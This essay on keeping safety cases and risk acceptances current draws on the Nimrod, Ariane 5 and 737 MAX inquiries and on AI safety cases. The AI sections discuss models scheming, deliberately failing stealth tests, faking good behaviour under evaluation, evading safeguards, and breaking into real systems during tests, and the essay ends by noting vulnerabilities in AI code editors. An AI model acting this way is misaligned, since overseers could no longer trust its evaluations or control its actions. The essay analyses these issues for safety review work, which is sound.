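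The company could wait until an indicator has been over its limit for three days before raising an alarm. If that cut false alarms to 73 a year, roughly one alarm in five would be real. At 200 dollars per investigation, the company would save about 131,000 dollars a year. If each failure costs 50,000 dollars a year while it lasts, three extra days on 20 failures would cost about 8,000 dollars. The same delay would be reckless for an assumption whose failure could do all its damage within hours, so the company should set the waiting time separately for each acceptance.

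Clymer and colleagues raise a related problem for AI. A developer unsure of its risk estimate can make every input pessimistic, but the evaluation may then "cry wolf" and lead to restrictions that bring no benefit. A developer that has twice strengthened its safeguards against a threat that never appeared will be slower to do so a third time.

### Assumptions that nobody thought to measure

Both approaches work best for assumptions that somebody has written down. In 2022 no one at the retail company would have built an indicator for whether a Maps key could open private files. The indicators it might have had, such as the daily number of map requests, would have stayed normal after the colleague enabled Gemini.

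The misuse safety case has gaps of the same kind. Its red team measures how hard it is to get harmful answers along one route to harm. The claim that the assistant adds no serious risk by any other route rests on experts' assessment of earlier tests. The safety case also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in real use. Part of the evidence for this is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That could stop being true of a more capable model without any change in the red team's figures.

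A dated review has a better chance of catching such changes, because a person can ask questions that no one anticipated. This may be why British nuclear regulation keeps both. ONR prefers operators to have "live" safety cases that they update as the plant changes. Yet its guide to periodic reviews says that even with continuous review, a full review is still needed every ten years, because separate smaller reviews are unlikely to show that the whole plant will be safe for the next decade.

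How the reviewer works matters as much as the review date. A yearly review that only went through the fields of the shop-finder record would have renewed the acceptance. To find the problem, the reviewer would have needed to ask what a stranger could do with the key today.

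## The view that the original authors cannot be relied on to reopen their own case

The engineer who approved the shop-finder key in 2022 would be a poor choice to ask, three years later, what a stranger could do with it, because she had already decided that a stranger could load some maps. Sceptics of safety cases think many reviews have this problem. People who wrote an argument look for evidence that it still holds, and they will find plenty in a system that has run for years without an accident. A review can then happen on schedule and still renew an outdated conclusion.

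### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineering professor, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) examines how regulators use them, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objections. Her main objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe starts by presuming that it is, collects evidence for that conclusion and tends to ignore other evidence. Leveson also objects that companies write safety cases after the design is finished, and that the work turns into a paperwork exercise.

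Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The problem is probably worse when authors return to an old case, because they then have a published conclusion to defend, much as Staw's business students had their own first choice.

More frequent reviews don't solve this. Suppose that at each yearly review, the authors have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing that an assumption has become false. They would catch 87.5 percent of such failures within three reviews. But if they reliably notice half of all possible failures and always miss the other half, they would still catch only 50 percent after three reviews, or thirty. Somebody else has to look for the rest, or the authors have to look in a different way.

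In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson proposes a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They go through every command a controller can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong moment, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Then they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

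For the online shop in month 20, the analysis might start with a parcel that reaches a stranger. One possible cause is that the AI assistant gives the command "change the delivery address" for the wrong customer. An analyst who asks how that could happen would find that the assistant's database account can change all 60,000 customers' records. She would discover this without reading the decision record or knowing that anyone had accepted the risk.

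A fresh analysis is slow, so a team with 200 recorded acceptances could not do one for each. It also leaves room for bias, since the analyst chooses which losses to consider and draws the diagram. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias in safety cases deserves consideration, but reject some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They add that people could ask the same questions about any safety activity.

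Leveson's most quoted claim is weaker than her point about bias. She wrote that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replied that the data did not support this. A comparison between industries would be hard to interpret anyway, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation.

Engineers can also use both methods. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* uses Leveson's analysis (STPA) together with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which many safety cases are drawn. If the team does the hazard analysis before writing the argument, the argument has to cover hazards that the team did not pick for convenience.

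### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies design flaws from three decades. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct. JPT's *Risk management* explains that the duct carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack that used the same hot air, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. By then, pipes at about 400 degrees Celsius ran through a compartment that fuel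 could enter and that had no fire suppression system. The Review concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and that the hot duct had ignited it.

Safety cases were not compulsory for British military aircraft until September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case therefore in effect forced a reopening of design decisions up to 33 years old. BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the Review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

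The Nimrod safety case failed at every stage. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task properly. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of the company's reports. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

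The Review found a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because much of it came from an earlier system that was used differently. For the first twenty years the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment, so those flights provided little evidence about the danger of an overflow during refuelling. The aircraft had also aged, and from the late 1990s the RAF flew it more intensively.

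In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the Nimrod aircraft's fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as normalisation of deviance, Vaughan's term for warnings that come to seem ordinary. He said that safety cases for old equipment were often "archaeological" exercises, in which consultants collected decades-old design documents and described the aircraft as originally designed, ignoring its age. The air and ground crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

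Distraction played a part as well as bias. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes the ministry's logistics organisation trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years while demand for the Nimrod grew. The leader of the project team gave the safety case less attention than it needed, partly because he was busy with savings and reorganisations. Even with the same belief, a team with enough time might at least have closed hazard H73.

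The Review also complicates the sceptics' argument because it says that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft were safe.

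### Google DeepMind's safety case

The Nimrod inquiry examined a safety case after people had died. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports an attempt to find the weaknesses in an AI safety case without waiting for an accident. The safety case, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, claims that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

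DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need two things to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or about four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed with John Rushby. Under this method, no credible doubt should remain that could change the conclusion. Reviewers therefore search for defeaters, specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Whoever defends the safety case has to answer each defeater, or assess the remaining doubt and openly accept it.

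Following advice from Leveson, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Two of them each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, listed its defeaters (reasons it might be wrong) and then criticised each other's lists. The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

Among other premises, the reviewers challenged DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated 2 billion dollars or more, without anyone needing to hide anything. Their other example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than 460 million dollars in 2012 after a faulty software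 release. This example is less convincing because the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which they defined as losses above a billion dollars or at least 100 deaths.

The reviewers also asked how much the test results proved. They found that the stealth results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use. They did not put numbers on this judgement, but an invented example shows how the strength of such evidence can vary. Suppose a model without the ability would fail every stealth test 95 percent of the time, and a model with the ability would do so 40 percent of the time, because the tests are too narrow or because it fails them on purpose. Someone who began with even odds and then saw a model fail every test should be about 70 percent sure that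 it lacks the ability. If later models are better at failing on purpose, so that the 40 percent becomes 80, the same result justifies only about 54 percent.

Three of the gaps they found would make it hard for anyone to tell when the safety case had expired:

- **The system.** The safety case does not show whether "AI model" means the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. If an engineer later gave the model a memory that lasts between sessions, nobody could tell whether the argument had ever covered that.
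- **The deployment.** The safety case applies to "internal deployment", without specifying which teams may use the model, for what work or under what oversight. It could mean a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The model's use could spread from the first group to the second without crossing any written boundary.
- **The end of validity.** The safety case has no account of what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The reviewers considered this a fundamental concern because developers want models with better situational awareness, which makes products more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to remove a limitation on which its own argument relied.

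An engineer who applied Kelly and McDermid's method after such a change would find nothing in the safety case to cross out. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. They also praised DeepMind for stating its argument openly, which made it possible to find the gaps. A developer can at least partly avoid the third gap. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic's report applied to future models only within a specified scope.

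### A risk that is low because the model is weak

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims about them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report, arguing among other things that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

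Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a low risk affects how long the risk will stay low. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is able to cause one, has harmful aims and gets past the safeguards. These figures are invented:

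| Model | Able to cause a catastrophe | Has harmful aims | Gets past safeguards | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, weak safeguards | 1% | 5% | 50% | 0.025% |
| More capable successor | 50% | 5% | 50% | 1.25% |
| Successor that also evades safeguards better | 50% | 5% | 80% | 2% |

The risk rises fifty- to eightyfold although the company has not loosened any rules. Another company might start with the same 0.025 percent risk, but with a model that is already 50 percent likely to be able to cause a catastrophe and safeguards that fail only 1 percent of the time. Greater ability alone can at most double that company's risk, as long as the safeguards work equally well against the more capable model. A risk accepted because the model is weak therefore needs a much earlier review date than one accepted because of tested safeguards, even if the two risks are identical at the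 start.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges the problem. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Bowman (2025) had already said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first such report, that the argument from lack of ability was "getting pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage. Without monitoring, models could already do considerable harm.

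Authors also have to judge whether one of their own triggers has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. When the evidence is this ambiguous, a company has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would require expensive work.

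### Safety cases throughout a system's life

Defenders of safety cases reply that the sceptics are describing bad ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that in industries such as aerospace, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is taken out of service. Engineers identify hazards early, when they can still change the design, and the argument records why they made those choices. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

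Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for advanced AI have been justifications written at the point of deployment. The developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could turn into "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. They share much of Leveson's diagnosis, but their remedy is to start work on the safety case earlier and keep doing it.

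This would help with some of the gaps in DeepMind's safety case. A team that had maintained a safety argument from the start of development would have had to describe the system it was building, and would have noticed when somebody added long-term memory. Dynamic safety cases, which link claims to live measurements, are meant to do the same after release. But under both approaches the same team still has to notice the problems, and a team can carefully maintain a mistaken argument for years.

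Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered Haddon-Cave's proposed "Risk Cases" and rejected them. But *MASSC Issue 3*, the ministry's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on lessons from the Nimrod.

Authors also have knowledge that outsiders lack. Bowman says that Anthropic's first report took about six months and required talking to hundreds of people, mostly to learn who would see a model's odd behaviour and how quickly they would respond. Along the way, the team found an untracked problem with file permissions that affected two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe it was studying. An outside reviewer with only the finished document would probably have missed it. Anthropic also asked a separate internal team to critique the report, and that team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

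### The limits of outside review

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent four person-months on a single round of comments. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and commented on a draft near the end but was not otherwise involved, so the reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing analyses that DeepMind may already have had. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. Their review appeared ten months after the description of the model was published. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report came out in October and November and concerned models from July. A developer that releases several models a year might not have a well-reviewed argument for each one until its successor is in use.

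The reviewers recommend that outsiders analyze for themselves what could go wrong before they read the developer's analysis, so that the developer's list does not limit theirs. This takes little effort. For the shop-finder page, a colleague could spend half an hour writing down what a stranger might do with the key, and only then open the decision record. She would have a fair chance of checking the project's list of enabled APIs.

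Access is harder to arrange. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

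Wider access came with limits on what could be published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that something is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

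Preparing for an outside review can reveal omissions before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

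Independence is a matter of degree. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, yet it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it. METR's embedded staff may come to share their hosts' assumptions after years of working beside them. The team that judged Assurance 2.0 to have worked well on DeepMind's safety case included one of the method's inventors, who has the same kind of interest in a favourable result as a safety case's author.

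Reviewers also need someone who is obliged to answer them. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The Nimrod's managers, by contrast, dismissed a warning from outside the project. In 1998 the RAF's flight safety inspectors reviewed the fleet and reported too few staff, declining experience and growing pressure on an old aircraft. A note of a meeting that September described their concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry started work on the Nimrod safety case less than three years later.

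## Whether a change is recognised as one: Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

A review rule can fail because nothing triggers a review of the old decision, or because people see the change and judge it too small to matter. A new rule may fix the first problem but does little about the second. The official inquiries into the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 are detailed enough to show which of these happened.

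### The number that outgrew its limit

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to a single calculation in software carried over from Ariane 4.

The rocket tracked its movements with two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one ready to take over. Each had gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. Before launch, part of each system's software worked out which way the system was facing. This part calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value passed that limit and the conversion failed.

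The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error. That made sense for a random hardware fault, because the backup would still work. But the backup ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

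When engineers designed the software, they considered this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. To keep the unit's computer within its maximum workload of 80 percent, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They accepted the risk on the assumption that the horizontal bias would stay well below the limit.

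The assumption held on Ariane 4 because of the rocket's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. As an invented example, suppose the value peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. That margin would have covered any ordinary variation between flights, but if the value grew in proportion to speed, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

The Board also found that the engineers had never fully analysed which values the variable might take after lift-off. The decision to accept the risk was therefore poorly supported from the start, and Ariane 4's flight path had kept it from causing a failure.

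The rocket did not need the calculation in flight, because the alignment results are useful only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the software kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that launch crews could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and did not need the feature, but the programme kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The Board presumed that engineers saw no reason to change software that had worked well.

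### What the Ariane reviews covered

Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to leave the three variables unprotected. The Board found no direct reference to their reasons in the source code. It concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended this.

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the inertial unit's requirements. As a result, the unit's tests never covered that flight path, though they did cover temperatures, vibration and other environmental conditions more severe than those expected on Ariane 5.

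Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed the error. The project planned to include the real inertial units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead. The engineers considered the real units already qualified. They also argued that the test signals would be too imprecise, that only a model could simulate failures, and that the unit and the simulator ran at different speeds. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought that a less precise test of the real unit would have been better than none. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

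Everyone on the project knew that Ariane 5 was a new rocket. But the change that mattered for the inertial unit was in the flight path, which the unit's specification left out. An engineer who checked only the unit itself for changes would have found almost none.

### How MCAS grew

In 2011 Boeing chose to fit larger engines to its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken when it should have changed smoothly.

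Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS was originally meant for high speeds and conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

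In an early hazard test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing later recorded this beside a typical response time of about four seconds. In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that crews would react within that time, as they would to a familiar fault called a runaway stabiliser. It did not rate an MCAS malfunction as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

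The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes another assumption in the safety assessment. A malfunction classed as "hazardous" had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The system could therefore have a failure probability of one in ten thousand and still meet the limit. The experts said this was not the industry's standard approach. The calculated probability would also rise if MCAS began to operate in more ordinary conditions.

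In early 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March the programme's senior managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old limit.

The larger limit made the crew's response time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. If both versions moved it at that rate, a single activation would have had these effects:

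| Crew's response time | Movement with the 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 degrees | 0.54 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the first movement. Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one before the next.

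### Which documents changed

Boeing updated the documents that engineers needed to build the new version, but several of the documents about its safety fell behind:

| Document | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Internal MCAS requirements | Updated with the 2.5-degree limit |
| Software requirements | Low-speed values added in Revision D, and the aircraft certified with Revision E |
| System safety assessment | Still based on Revision C of the software requirements |
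| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Not updated to describe the low-speed role |
| Flight crew manual | References to MCAS removed |

Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. This reasoning had some basis, because the same stabiliser movement has a stronger effect when the aircraft flies faster. But Boeing had considered MCAS largely on its own. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off a stall warning and give false airspeed and altitude readings, so the crew would have to recognise the stabiliser problem among several alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the old assumptions about how crews respond to a faulty sensor no longer held with MCAS, and that Boeing had carried them over without formally validating them.

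Boeing also left its study of combined failures unchanged when it added MCAS, because the study already included a worst case that Boeing rated as catastrophic. In that case, one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely while the other gave false readings. The study therefore never examined what false readings from a single sensor could do on an aircraft with MCAS, and that failure occurred in both crashes.

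In December 2015, an engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated MCAS activations, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting a week later, participants decided that the problem needed no redesign.

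### What the FAA was told

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they planned to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which earlier 737s already had. MCAS was part of that system, so the description was technically accurate, but it made a new function easier to overlook.

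About three hours after the managers approved the redesign in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

Boeing says that it repeatedly told the FAA about the expanded role and that FAA staff saw it during flight tests. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, accept that some communications mentioned the new operating range. The FAA may have received the information without the people assessing safety ever seeing it in a usable form. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found descriptions of MCAS scattered across several documents and groups, and concluded that the certification papers would not have shown FAA specialists its key details. The FAA had kept the right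 to approve two safety documents related to MCAS, but handed that right to Boeing's own certification staff between December 2016 and January 2017. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

None of this clearly broke the rules. The international experts found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft designs, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found no "noncompliances". The rule covers only changed and affected parts. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside it. The experts recommended extending the rule to parts that affect a change, which would have included the sensors.

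On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading made MCAS push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that ordered airlines to give crews the runaway-stabiliser procedure but did not mention MCAS. The 737 MAX stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

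### What each kind of trigger would have needed

The inertial unit had no effective trigger for reassessment because its reviewers never had to compare it with the new flight path. At Boeing, managers formally approved the change to MCAS, and engineers then judged that it did not require a new safety assessment. The unchanged sensor was closer to Ariane's inertial unit, because the rule did not require anyone to examine it.

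A stricter change test, requiring new analysis whenever a safety-related limit rises by more than 10 percent, would probably have caught the MCAS redesign. The test would have applied to the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, whatever anyone thought about the critical speed, but it would have missed the Ariane error because nobody had raised a limit in the inertial unit. To catch that error, the unit's documents would have needed to state a condition such as "Valid only while the horizontal bias stays below 32,767", and someone would have had to check it against Ariane 5's flight path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted such a declaration for all mission-critical equipment.

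An expiry date alone would have done little. Reviews of the inertial unit every five years during Ariane 4's service would have found the assumption true each time, with successful flights as evidence. Yearly reviews of MCAS would have taken place twice between the redesign and the first crash, but a reviewer who trusted the existing assessment would have renewed it. It would have been better to require, at certification, that the safety assessment and the software refer to the same revision. A clerk could have seen that the assessment referred to revision C and the software to revision E. Boeing might still have answered that high speed was the critical case, but it would have had to give the FAA that reason in writing, where a specialist could have challenged it.

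Monitoring Ariane 5 in flight would have been useless, because the two units failed almost together and the rocket broke up about two seconds later. Monitoring the horizontal bias on Ariane 4 would have shown a healthy margin. Measuring it would have helped only in a simulation of the new flight path, which the project left out. For MCAS, Boeing already had a useful measurement. Its assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but a test pilot had taken more than ten. That one response shows that a trained pilot can exceed the assumed time, though not how most crews would behave. Boeing updated the document containing that result six times between 2015 and 2018, but didn't treat the result as a reason to reject the assumption and never gave the document to the FAA.

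Better information would have helped outside reviewers more than greater independence. The Ariane reviews included external experts, but the reasoning about the three variables was hard to find. The Board asked that future reviewers examine the substance of arguments, not merely check that each verification had been done. The FAA was independent of Boeing, but the office that oversaw the company had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. A short document describing MCAS as a whole, including its sensor, limit, speed range and assumed crew response, would have given the FAA's engineers a better chance of assessing the system.

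### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

All these suggestions come from people who know how the flights ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone who reads about the horizontal bias today has the same difficulty, because the reports have already picked it out.

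The engineers had no such help. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board notes that reviews in a programme of that size resolve thousands of problems, and that errors of this type are not easy to find. The question about a single sensor looks like an obvious warning when a report prints it in large capitals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Nobody has counted how many questions in such records expressed equal worry about features that never caused trouble.

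Some of the inquiries' claims about what could have happened differently are better supported than others. The Board says that a test with Ariane 5's flight path would have exposed the error, and the later simulation directly supports this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but it depends on what busy specialists would have noticed and whether their managers would have supported them, which no simulation can show.

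Choosing only accidents creates a separate problem. Suppose researchers examine four accidents that followed design changes, and find that in three of them the company had not updated its safety assessment. This seems to show that outdated assessments are dangerous. But the same four accidents could come from either of these invented industries, each with 1,000 changes:

| | Changes without an updated assessment | Accidents among them | Changes with an updated assessment | Accidents among them |
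|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 300 | 3 (1 percent) | 700 | 1 (0.14 percent) |
| Industry B | 900 | 3 (0.33 percent) | 100 | 1 (1 percent) |

In industry A, changes without an updated assessment are seven times as likely to end in an accident as changes with one. In industry B they are only a third as likely, perhaps because engineers there update the assessment only for the most dangerous changes. Accident reports alone aren't enough to tell the two industries apart.

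The same applies to the rules for changed aircraft. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. According to the letter that opens the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and the FAA's certification process had played a major part in that record. The review covered the flight controls of one aircraft, so its findings can't show whether safety assessments on other aircraft also lag two revisions behind the software.

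Reusing old software also prevents accidents, because newly written software has faults of its own, but inquiries don't record the accidents that were prevented. To estimate how much a stricter review would help, researchers would have to start with a sample of changes whose outcomes they did not know. They could record which assumptions each change affected and which assessments the company updated, and only then look up what happened. They would also need to include dangerous changes that a review stopped, which are seldom reported publicly.

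## Whether review rules catch a change in what the AI can do

Ariane 5 had a new flight path and the 737 MAX had a new limit in its software, so a reviewer who looked in the right place could have found a change. A team can install a more capable AI model without any such change, so a rule that reopens old decisions only when the design changes may never apply. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 help show how serious this gap is. Three rest mainly on OpenAI's own accounts, so they can't show whether other developers do better or worse.

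### Old editor features and new agents

Code editors have long had features that would be dangerous if a stranger could control them. Some download a description of a file's format from whatever web address the file specifies, and some run whatever checking program a settings file points to. This risk was tolerable as long as the person changing those files was normally the developer, who could already run any program on the machine.

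Editor makers then added AI agents that read web pages and project files and write files themselves. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI editors and coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Twenty-four had received CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for security flaws. Every AI editor Marzouk tested was vulnerable.

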